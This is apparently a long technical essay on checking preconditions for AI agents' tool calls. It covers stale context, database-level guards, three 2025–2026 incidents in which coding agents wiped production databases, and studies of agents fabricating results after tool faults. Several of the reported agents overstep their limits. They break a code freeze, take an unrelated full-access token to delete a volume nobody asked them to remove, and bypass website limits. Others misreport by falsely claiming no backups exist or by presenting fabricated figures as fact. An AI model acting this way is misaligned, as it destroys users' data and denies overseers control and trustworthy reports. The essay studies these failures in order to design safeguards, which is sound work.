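Writing and checking a proof takes time, during which the agent's view of the state can go out of date. Each request therefore states how many control steps, n, it must remain valid for. In each step, the Airlock reads the state and maintains the contract. The proof has to hold for every state that up to n steps could produce, so a larger n gives the agent more time but requires it to prove more. For example, if the travel budget is 2,000 euros, 900 are already committed, and the agent sees a hotel price of 1,000,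 the total starts at 1,900. If the model allows the price to rise by up to 20 euros per step, the total can reach 1,900 + 20n after n steps. Ignoring any rise during the booking itself, a proof exists only for n up to 5.

With this design, the paper proves that the contract's clauses hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The proof concerns the formal description, and protection in the real world depends on further conditions:

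- The model of each tool includes everything that can happen during a call.
- The Airlock's records are true of the world. "The hotel confirmed on 3 May" remains true after a cancellation, but "the room is booked" does not.
- The clauses express what the parties want. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, permits a useless trip.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

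A proof can therefore show that Kim Larsen is on a list of approved recipients, but not that the user meant her. The paper also does not settle whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough in practice.

### What the model read earlier

Most agents have no Airlock and rely on what the model has read. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, points out that an agent's accumulated observations are its only basis for the next call. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) shows how this goes wrong with a small online shop. An agent reads in a configuration file that shipping is free for orders of $100 or more. Someone then lowers the minimum to $50 without the agent's knowledge. When asked about a $60 order, the agent answers that shipping is not free. An observation is stale in this sense if it is still in the model's input but rereading the same source would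 give a different result.

In their experiment, a file contained a false statement when the model read it, and the benchmark restored the true one immediately afterwards. The table gives the number of correct answers in 40 tasks:

| What happened after the change | GLM 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| The model received a notice that the file had changed | 23 | 26 | 31 |
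| The model had to view the old and new text | 31 | 36 | 38 |
| The orchestrator repaired the model's input | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice helped mainly when it led GLM 5.2 to reread the file. The model was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread the file after the notice, and in 6 of the other 22 tasks.

The last row shows the researchers' own system, Concord, which records which file each observation came from and watches for changes. After a small edit, it corrects the old text in the model's input. After a large one, it removes the text and makes the model read the file again. The perfect score comes from tasks built around this one problem, and every change in them went through an editing tool that Concord monitored. It would miss a change made by another program. It also doesn't correct any plan or summary that the model has already written from the old text.

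### Where each check has to sit

A fresh reading can still go out of date before the call takes effect. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different checks handle this problem. In one of its sixteen operations, an agent promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, after reading that it has passed validation. Before the write, another program may add a harmless audit note or record that validation has failed, which would make the promotion unsafe. Either change raises the snapshot's version number from 17 to 18.

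A database can test the version or the condition itself in the same operation that makes the change. A simplified test of the condition looks like this:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'snap_12'
  AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND promoted = false
```

If validation has failed in the meantime, the command changes nothing. The researchers ran such operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and forced a change into the gap before the write:

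| Check | Calls blocked after a harmless change | Unsafe writes, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 0% | 45.5% |
| Version number, tested in the write | 80% | 0% |
| Condition, tested in the write | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% covers every attempt with a harmful change, so the separate check stopped none of them. But this test used the worst possible timing. When changes came at random moments, the separate check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, while writing without any check reached 66% under the same heavy load. A check therefore removes nearly all the risk when the call follows it closely.

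A condition check can only catch problems covered by the declared conditions. The researchers added five undeclared dangers, such as an expired approval or a newer snapshot that somebody had already promoted. The condition check missed all five, while the version check stopped three because they altered the record in question. A version check is therefore safer when the list of conditions may be incomplete, although it produces many false rejections.

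The version number used in the check must come from the orchestrator's record of what it read, not from the model. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the model had written into its call, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 44% of its calls, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed.

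Small open models also repeated rejected calls less often when the rejection message was more specific. After a harmful change, they retried the same call in 48% of cases when told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

Taken together, the designs suggest the following places for the checks:

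| Condition | Who has the information | Where to check | How old the reading may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file exists in the agent's own workspace | The workspace | The orchestrator, just before the call | Milliseconds if other programs write there; otherwise, since the last change by the agent |
| The user means Kim Osei | The user | A question before the call | Until the user changes the request |
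| An approval came before the refund | The record of the session | The orchestrator | Any age, because a past event stays true |
| The approval is still valid | The approval system | The operation that pays the refund | No gap at all |
| The reference image still exists | The image store | The operation that reads the image | No gap at all |

The condition in the fourth row is the hardest to satisfy when the approval and the payment are in different systems. In the PostgreSQL experiment, 9.1% of writes were unsafe when the agent checked a separate authorisation service first and a withdrawal arrived before the write. Even within one database, a check can miss a change in another table. The researchers had a program add a reference to a file while an agent was deleting the file. A delete command that also searched the table of references missed the new one in all 100 trials, because it used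 a snapshot taken before the reference was final. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record first, so every program that can add a reference must follow the same rule. For separate services, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the authorisation service issue a token and that the system making the change validate it as part of the write.

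## Agents that changed live systems by mistake, 2025 and 2026

Between July 2025 and July 2026, AI coding agents wiped three production databases, which serve running applications. Developers usually try changes first on a separate copy in a test, development or staging environment, where a mistake does no harm. In all three cases, the agent sent a well-formed command and the system behind the tool carried it out. The command's precondition was false because the target was live data, which the agent treated as something it could change or delete.

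### Replit: one database for testing and production

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs the code. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. The agent deleted the live database during the freeze, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. Statements by Lemkin and Replit give this sequence:

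1. Lemkin ordered the freeze. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent was also under a rule to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".
2. The agent, working in development, deleted data without asking.
3. The deletion hit live data because Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains.
4. The agent told Lemkin that no rollback was possible and that no automatic backups existed.
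5. Both statements were wrong. Replit confirmed that a backup had restored the database, and it called the agent's claim a hallucination (SFist (2025) has the details).

The application was a demonstration, though it held real data, and Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

Two preconditions were false. The user had not permitted any change, and the database was not a test copy. The user had stated the freeze in the conversation, where the orchestrator could have found it, but it was only an instruction to the model. The second precondition was harder to check because one database served every purpose, so no program could tell test data from live data.

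Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" in a statement that NDTV reprints. His team began separating development from production databases that weekend. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that, for new applications, changes now go to a development database and developers have to move them into production by hand. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. In that mode, the model would be unable to break a freeze, which is otherwise only a request.

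### PocketOS: a token with more power than its owner knew

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its production database to Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes the following steps:

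1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a string that proves a caller's identity to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. From the command line, it sent Railway the request `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier.
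5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane's customers had no record of who was coming to collect cars the next morning. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt some of the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The false condition was that the volume held only staging data. Railway was best placed to know what the volume held, because it ran the service that used it, but the agent could also have looked this up. Cursor's program had less information. A tool that runs any shell command takes a single string, so a schema check accepts both a command that deletes a database and one that lists files. To detect the danger, the program would have had to parse the command and identify what `volumeDelete` does at Railway.

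Crane quotes a rule in the agent's instructions against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a request to a hosting company.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete storage. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, which makes each one "effectively root". Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within a project, and outside applications can request finer permissions from a user. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that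 the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

The two accounts agree that the deletion involved a full-access token that the agent found on disk. Crane's claim that tokens could not be limited at all conflicts with Railway's list, but the list partly supports his complaint. Apart from the permissions for outside applications, it includes no token restricted to an operation such as changing domains. A token limited to the staging environment would have blocked this call, but a token for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to production and might still have allowed the deletion.

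The developer gave the model access to a computer that had a powerful token stored in a file. Some reports describe this less exactly. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, for example, writes that he gave the model access to the production environment.

### Claude Opus 5: a live database in the field for a disposable one

The third loss happened on 28 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework a personal website that compares software tools. The agent worked with Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. Migrations are the scripts that have changed this structure over time, and `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of the structure. If one version exists only as a folder of migrations, Prisma needs a second, disposable database, called the shadow database. Prisma empties the shadow database,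 replays the migrations in it and examines the result.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, gives the fullest account of the session:

1. The developer connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the structure by itself.
2. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as `--shadow-database-url`.
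3. Prisma emptied the database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations.
4. A few minutes later, the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not contain them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

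The command was safe only if the database at this address was disposable, and it was not. Like the thruster data that misled the navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter, the address was in a valid form but had the wrong meaning. Live and disposable databases both have ordinary addresses. The command's name gave no warning either, since a "diff" normally only reads data.

The agent had been working on the live database through that address, so it had the information to avoid the mistake. Prisma could have caught the simplest version of it by comparing the shadow database's address with the main one's. Its documentation instead included a warning to developers not to use the same value for both. Comparing addresses would miss a database with two addresses, so a safer test would look for a marker inside the database showing that it may be emptied.

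Prisma's next version removes the shadow database. Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma 8 works out a migration by comparing two versions of the declared structure, without connecting to any database. Each step of a migration then has a test before it and a test after it. For adding a telephone column to a table of users, they amount to a Hoare triple:

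{the column is missing} add the column {the column exists}

The database also stores the version of its current structure, and a migration will not run unless that version is the one it was written for. Madden writes that this stops a migration sent to the wrong address, but if the test and live databases are at the same version, a migration meant for one will pass the check on the other.

### Credentials, confirmation and reversible deletion

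Five checks could have prevented the losses or made them easy to repair:

| Check | Replit | PocketOS | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials limited to the task | Missing; read-only access during the freeze would have been enough | Missing; a token for staging would have been enough | Missing; the agent could write to the live database |
| Separate environments | Missing | Present, but the token worked in both | Missing for this agent, which worked on the live database |
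| Confirmation by a person | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Delayed deletion | None reported | In the dashboard, but not for calls by software | Missing |
| Separate backups | Present, though the agent denied it | Present at Railway, but not visible to the customer | Partial |

Limited credentials are the only check in the table that would have stopped all three calls without anyone having to recognise them as dangerous. The database or hosting service refuses any operation the credential doesn't permit, even if the model or orchestrator has misidentified the target. But limiting one credential does little if the agent can find a stronger one. Railway now recommends that agents connect through its Model Context Protocol server, where the user chooses the permitted projects in a browser and no token stays on disk. An agent that finds an old account token in a file can still bypass that server,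 much as the PocketOS agent bypassed the safeguards in Railway's dashboard.

Whether a confirmation step helps depends on who confirms and what they see. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that no agent can complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet his standard, because an agent that can send the volume's identifier can also send its name. Approval by text message would meet it unless the agent can read the person's messages.

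In the Opus 5 case, a person asked to approve `prisma migrate diff` might well have agreed, since nothing in the command refers to deletion. A useful approval prompt would have said that 22 tables were about to lose their data. Prisma 8 comes closer to this when updating a development database, because it lists the operations that would destroy data and the user consents only to those. With Prisma's older `--accept-data-loss` option, the user consented to any data loss the command caused.

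Delayed deletion helps even when every earlier check has failed. Before the PocketOS loss, Railway's dashboard kept a deleted volume for 48 hours, but its API deleted it at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After PocketOS, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

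The old design also had a weak default. An earlier post by Abdelwahab describes a function that delays a deletion only if the call asks for a delay and includes certain details, such as the user. Otherwise, it deletes the volume immediately. Whether or not the PocketOS call went through this function, an incomplete request should have a result that someone can undo.

Making deletion reversible changes the postcondition. A successful call now means that the volume will be gone in 48 hours unless someone cancels, not that it is already gone. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw volumes still listed after deleting them, concluded that the calls had failed and kept repeating them. An agent that checks its own work could draw the same conclusion and look for a more forceful way to delete. The result of the call should therefore state when the deletion takes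 effect and how to cancel it.

A backup doesn't protect data if the call that deletes the data can also delete the backup. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane believed that his were lost. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made Crane's own backups look unavailable. For more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. Lemkin had a similar but smaller problem, because he first heard about the backups from the agent that had deleted his data.

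### When an error leaves the next step to the model

The PocketOS deletion began when a credential mismatch error stopped the agent's original task, and the agent responded by removing what it took to be the obstacle. Returning an error to the model is good practice for a misspelled field or a date in the past, because the model can correct the call. It is riskier when the error means the action should not happen at all.

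Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes such cases on real websites. Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, in most cases the model could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

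After a precondition check rejects a call, the model may still try another tool, address or credential that the check doesn't cover. Operators of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine also continued after errors, but only by pressing a single key, whereas an agent with a shell and an internet connection can search for alternatives. A condition that must never be violated therefore has to be enforced on every route, usually in the system that stores the data. The orchestrator can also return correctable errors to the model, but end the task or ask the user after a refusal.

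An error message can lead an agent to override a safeguard. Madden quotes database tools that block a dangerous command but name the option that overrides the block, as in "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". A person may read this as a warning, but a model trying to get the command to succeed can take it as the next step. Madden attributes another loss to such a message, in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables. Prisma's new messages instead list steps that fix the underlying problem and are safe on both live and test databases.

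Anthropic thinks some of its failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated the permitted targets, actions and network limits. Park's summary adds that the company does not rely on such detailed instructions, because people give models unclear tasks every day. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Clear instructions can also be false, as in four earlier incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

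### What the accounts can support

The evidence is strongest for the final command in the PocketOS case. Crane and Railway have opposing interests, yet both published the same request and agree that an agent sent it with a token from a local file. The earlier steps, including the search for the token, rest mainly on Crane's account. The account of the Opus 5 loss comes only from the developer, although Prisma's documented behaviour explains how the command could have emptied the database. Retellings have also introduced errors, such as one report in the AI Incident Database that dates this loss to early August, although Antipov's article had already appeared on 30 July.

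The agents' own explanations are much weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware quotes Replit's agent as writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. When a model explains an earlier action, it generates new text from the conversation so far. That text can be plausible without describing the process that led to the action, and a question that presumes guilt encourages an admission. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution because part of the story came from the chatbot. Replit's agent also made a factual error about the backups.

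Logs are a better source than the agent's explanation. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a team whose agent had wiped a production database. The team established when the wipe happened by matching a timestamp in the agent's log with the first new user record in the empty database, which appeared 72 seconds later.

These accounts cannot show how often agents destroy data, because nobody counts the commands that went well and dramatic losses attract the most attention. A person's mistake may attract very little. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, azarapersi reports running the same Prisma command with the same wrong address and losing a live business's database. There was no backup, and the only reply was an automated message saying that Railway could not restore the data. The incidents therefore cannot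 show whether agents make this mistake more often than people do.

### Model, user or provider

Madden blames the interface: "These catastrophic failures aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." He works for the company that makes Prisma and was announcing a version without the fault, so he has an interest in this argument, but the forum posts support it. One person passed a live database as the shadow database and another deleted the wrong Railway volume, apparently without an agent in either case. Crane also blames Railway's interface, along with Cursor's safeguards, and defers the model's share of the blame to a later article.

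Others blame the user. On sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway customer wrote that people would be fine if they kept production keys out of random files. The Stack dismissed the Replit affair as a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent's claim that no rollback existed. In another incident in 2026, Alexey Grigorev's website lost two and a half years of records, including snapshots, before he recovered them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributes the loss to poor supervision and notes that Claude had advised against the shared set-up he chose.

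Lemkin blamed the agent, asking how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Abdelwahab also stresses that nobody had told the PocketOS agent to delete anything and that it decided to do so itself. The developer in the Opus 5 case complained that weaker models had never wiped the database. One person's experience is weak evidence about the models, since the result also depends on which commands each had reason to run.

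The PocketOS case is the hardest to attribute to the interface alone. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April had meant to delete a volume, whereas nobody had asked the agent to delete one, and it took a credential that nobody had given it for the task. A better interface would have limited the damage, but the agent's decision would still have been a bad one. The Opus 5 case fits Madden's view better, because one misplaced address caused a command for comparing two structures to empty a database. In the Replit case, the user had forbidden the change, so the remaining causes are the agent's disregard of the freeze and Replit's decision to use one database for both testing and production.

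## Generation tools: how an invalid request becomes a plausible output and spreads

A generation tool is a generative model used as a tool. It turns almost any text into an output of the expected type, so the output rarely shows whether the request was valid. An image model, for example, usually returns a picture even when it cannot draw what was requested. By contrast, when a program tries to update a database record that does not exist, the database returns a result showing that nothing changed.

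As a Hoare triple, what such a tool reliably offers is

{the prompt is a string} generate {there is a picture}

This is true but not very useful, because the user wants a picture that matches the request. No image model is guaranteed to produce one for every prompt, and few tool descriptions include the conditions under which a match is likely.

### Thirty-seven lost tokens

Stable Diffusion, a family of publicly downloadable image models, uses a text encoder called CLIP to turn the prompt into numbers that guide image generation. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) explains that the encoder takes a sequence of 77 tokens. The software pads shorter prompts and cuts off anything over the limit. In *Run the demo will cause a waring*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user's prompt for a picture of a medieval witch came to 114 tokens,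 so 37 never reached the model.

Suppose `generate_image` runs on such a model. The loss then travels as follows:

1. The user wants a poster background showing a lighthouse at dusk, describes the sea and sky at length, and adds that the top third must stay empty for a title.
2. The model writes a prompt of 114 tokens with the empty space as its last condition. The schema accepts any string.
3. The tool's software keeps the first 77 tokens and drops the rest, including the condition.
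4. The image model draws an attractive lighthouse whose lamp reaches the top edge.
5. The tool returns the picture without an error flag, and the orchestrator records a successful call.
6. The model has its own full prompt in its input but has not looked at the picture. It tells the user that the top third is free.

Every component worked as its programmers intended. The false statement in the last step comes from treating the request as a description of the result.

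In the witch example, the software printed a warning that listed the dropped words. That helps a person at a terminal, but an orchestrator that gets only the picture doesn't receive the warning. Another user, in *What happens if I exceed the number of tokens*, tried an overlong prompt on a hosted web page and got no warning. The end of the prompt seemed to have influenced the picture, so the user could not tell whether the service had cut anything.

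Newer models have higher limits but often still truncate prompts that exceed them. *i1* (2026) describes an open image model that cuts prompts from the right at 256 tokens, which the paper says follows mainstream practice. This removes the end of the prompt, where people tend to put exceptions and afterthoughts. *InfoVis* (2026), a system for generating presentation slides, allows 4,096 tokens and also truncates longer prompts. If a tool's description omits its model's limit, the caller faces an undeclared restriction, like the range limit in Ariane 5's guidance software.

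### Why a longer limit is not enough

*DetailMaster* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 image models on 4,116 prompts that averaged 285 tokens. SD-XL, a Stable Diffusion model with CLIP's 77-token limit, put 11% of the people, animals and objects in the right place. OpenAI's GPT Image-1, which doesn't have that limit, put 54% in the right place, and the rest were misplaced or missing.

These two models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained four versions of one model to separate the effect of the limit from that of the training data. The table shows how often each version correctly drew the relationships between things in the prompt, such as a dog behind a chair:

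| | Trained on short prompts | Trained on long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 77 tokens | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 10.1% | 13.1% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that long training prompts matter more than a higher limit. The difference is small and holds on six of their eight measures, but not for backgrounds and style. Their other result, that accuracy fell as prompts grew longer, is clearer and held in all ten models for which they compared prompt lengths.

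Long prompts can cause two problems for an image tool. The prompt may exceed the encoder's limit, a precondition that ordinary code can test. Detail is also lost gradually as prompts get longer, with no threshold to test for, so a prompt within the limit can still produce a picture that omits half of what it describes. *STRICT* (2025), which asked models to draw pictures containing given passages of text, found an extreme form of this loss. When the passage was longer than about 200 characters, many models returned a natural-looking scene on the subject of the text, with no text in it.

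### Checks before generation

Counting tokens takes little compute. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) counted them in the prompts for 62,094 medical images, because adding the patient's age, sex and race would make each prompt longer. The addition took 7 tokens and pushed only 5 prompts over the limit, so truncation could not explain the differences in image quality that the paper reports. The count has to come from the encoder's own tokenizer, since a schema's character limit only approximates a token limit.

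A tool can refuse a prompt that is too long. Modular's *PromptTooLongError*, an error type in software for running models, includes the prompt's token count and the maximum allowed, so the calling program does not have to extract them from the message text. The documentation suggests that a caller might truncate the prompt and retry. Truncating the poster prompt would repeat the original loss, but the orchestrator would know about it and could shorten the description of the sea instead.

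Other faulty requests produce errors because they go to conventional software. *VICoT-Agent* (2025), which describes a system for analysing satellite images, reports that the system's model sometimes wrote wrong file paths, regions outside the picture or arguments of the wrong type. The image-processing tools rejected these calls, and the agent used the error messages to adjust its next call. A generative model has no comparable check to make it reject an equally mistaken description of a scene.

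### Checks on the finished output

HuggingGPT (2023), whose published code is the JARVIS assistant discussed earlier, used a language model to select specialised models and combine their outputs. Several newer systems check an output before passing it on. The image agent in *RS-Gen* (2026) compares each candidate picture with the request before releasing it. *ImageRSI* (2026) first turns the request into a list of requirements, such as objects, counts, positions and exact wording. It accepts a picture only if the score is high enough and no defect triggers a veto.

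ImageRSI bases its scores on the request and the picture. Only a later step reads the prompt sent to the image model, to work out a repair. A checker that instead compared the picture with the surviving 77 tokens would not detect the missing lighthouse.

Exact wording is the easiest requirement to check with ordinary code. In the InfoVis benchmark, a language model lists the text that the request requires, and a text-recognition program reads the finished slide. The score is

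10 − 9 × (character edits needed / characters required), but at least 1

If the title should be "Harbour Festival" and the slide has "Harbor Festival", one of 16 characters is missing and the score is 9.4. A slide with no text scores 1. Unrequested text elsewhere on the slide does not lower the score, so this check would miss an invented sponsor.

Layout and style require a model judge. The InfoVis researchers found that GPT-4.1's scores agreed with human rankings on which of two slides was better in 88.7% of pairs. This is limited evidence for an automatic check, because the better of two slides may still be unacceptable. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) tests narrower questions about figures drawn by code. One of its verifiers lists the properties the new figure should have and judges each separately. Another writes a small program to measure a colour, shape or position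 in the rendered figure.

A tool can also discard evidence about which outputs need checking. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) gives an agent a tool also called `generate_image`, which draws several candidates but always returns only one. The candidates vary little for simple edits and a lot for hard requests such as floor plans. If the tool also reported how much they differed, the orchestrator could better decide which pictures to inspect.

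Generated code allows stronger checks because a program can compile and run it. *ADK Arena* (2026), which has a language model write whole agents, first tests whether the code compiles and loads, then scans it for more than 40 known mistakes, all without running the agent or calling a model. After the agent runs, it checks that the result is not empty and has the right type. But these are mostly checks of form. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents checking a chess program that accepted superficial evidence, such as code that compiled, although the program did not properly implement the rules of chess.

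### What agents do with a wrong result

Researchers measure how agents react to a bad result by using fault injection, which means making a tool fail in a chosen way at a chosen moment. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, did this with six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Three of the four faults produced an explicit error. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

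| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents would have flagged some of the wrong values even if those values had been correct. If agents raise false alarms equally often whether or not the value is wrong, they recognised about 44% of the wrong values, because (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 0.44. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors.

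An instruction to check every result did not improve detection of wrong values in the one model family Kraishan tested it on, where the rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models that reason at length before acting detected fewer problems than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action more often. The two groups recovered about equally often.

Recovery is hard to measure because an agent's runs vary so much. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a wrong value, the rate was 60.4%, which is within normal variation. Kraishan compared only the final state of the environment, so the comparison misses harms that leave it unchanged, such as an agent reading a wrong account balance and reporting it to the user.

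Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the answers themselves. Four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server through 2,100 runs with an injected fault. The researchers distinguished correct answers, honest reports of failure and fabrications, meaning wrong or unsupported values presented as fact:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
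|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data comes back | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The data are malformed | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| The call times out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| The service requires a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| The system denies permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000. The true total was $48,750. The agent had added the rows correctly, and nothing in them indicated that the rest were missing.

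To confirm that the content of the result caused the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the timing of the fault fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Models fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit statement that the data were unavailable. They describe the type of fault as more important than the model, but fault type explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, so neither predicts a single run well.

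Both studies introduced the fault in the tool's result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) introduced it in the request, which is closer to an unmet precondition. After the model wrote its first call, the test program replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs in which the altered call ran without errors, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In most of the runs that went wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right value.

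Many of the models Gurram tested were old, and the prompt did not include the tools' schemas, so current agents may do better. The comparison of scoring methods is more durable. Three model judges, given only a task description to compare the answer with, estimated the damage at 2.5 percentage points instead of 22. A fluent report on the weather in Manchester looks much like a correct answer to a judge that does not check which call produced it.

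Gurram also found agents that reported results without running any tool. These models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the orchestrator accepted the answer without running the call. This accounted for 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran. An orchestrator can prevent it by not accepting a final answer while a call is pending.

*SSCBench* (2026) cautions that in all such experiments, two agents can end with the same wrong answer for different reasons. After a fault, later tool calls may reveal the truth in time, too late or never, so one agent may have ignored a contradiction while the other had no chance to see one.

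### How an error passes between agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents, so one agent's output becomes another's input. In the final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues examined 1,642 records of such systems at work, drawn from seven frameworks. They developed their list of 14 failure types from 150 of those records, with high agreement between the human annotators (κ = 0.88). The types fall into three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and missing or inadequate verification.

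The verification failures resemble the half-empty sales table. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised the success rate of ChatDev, a system whose agents write software together, by 15.6 percentage points. Checks of individual parts had missed errors that appeared only when the program was compared with what the user wanted.

Later work found the same pattern in multi-agent systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate the probability of an event. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the last one gave a confident figure. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without a hard error, and that language models judging the same final answer disagree about what went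 wrong.

Formatting errors are much easier to catch. *MASLab* (2025) traced 57% of one system's failures on a set of mathematics problems to replies in the wrong format, which a schema check can detect or constrained decoding can prevent.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends Cemri and colleagues' list of failures to agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Some of the original failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot occur in this setting. Others become more severe, and some new ones arise only when agents have separate owners. An agent in such a team often cannot open its partner's files to verify a statement, so it depends even more on its partner's promises.

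The arrangement of the agents also affects how far an error spreads. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, fed errors into six arrangements and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They used these measurements to predict which set-ups would pass on the most error. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the structure. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent their method selected raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and token use by 16% compared with no retrieval. That comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent rather than from having evidence at all.

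### Fifty steps at two per cent

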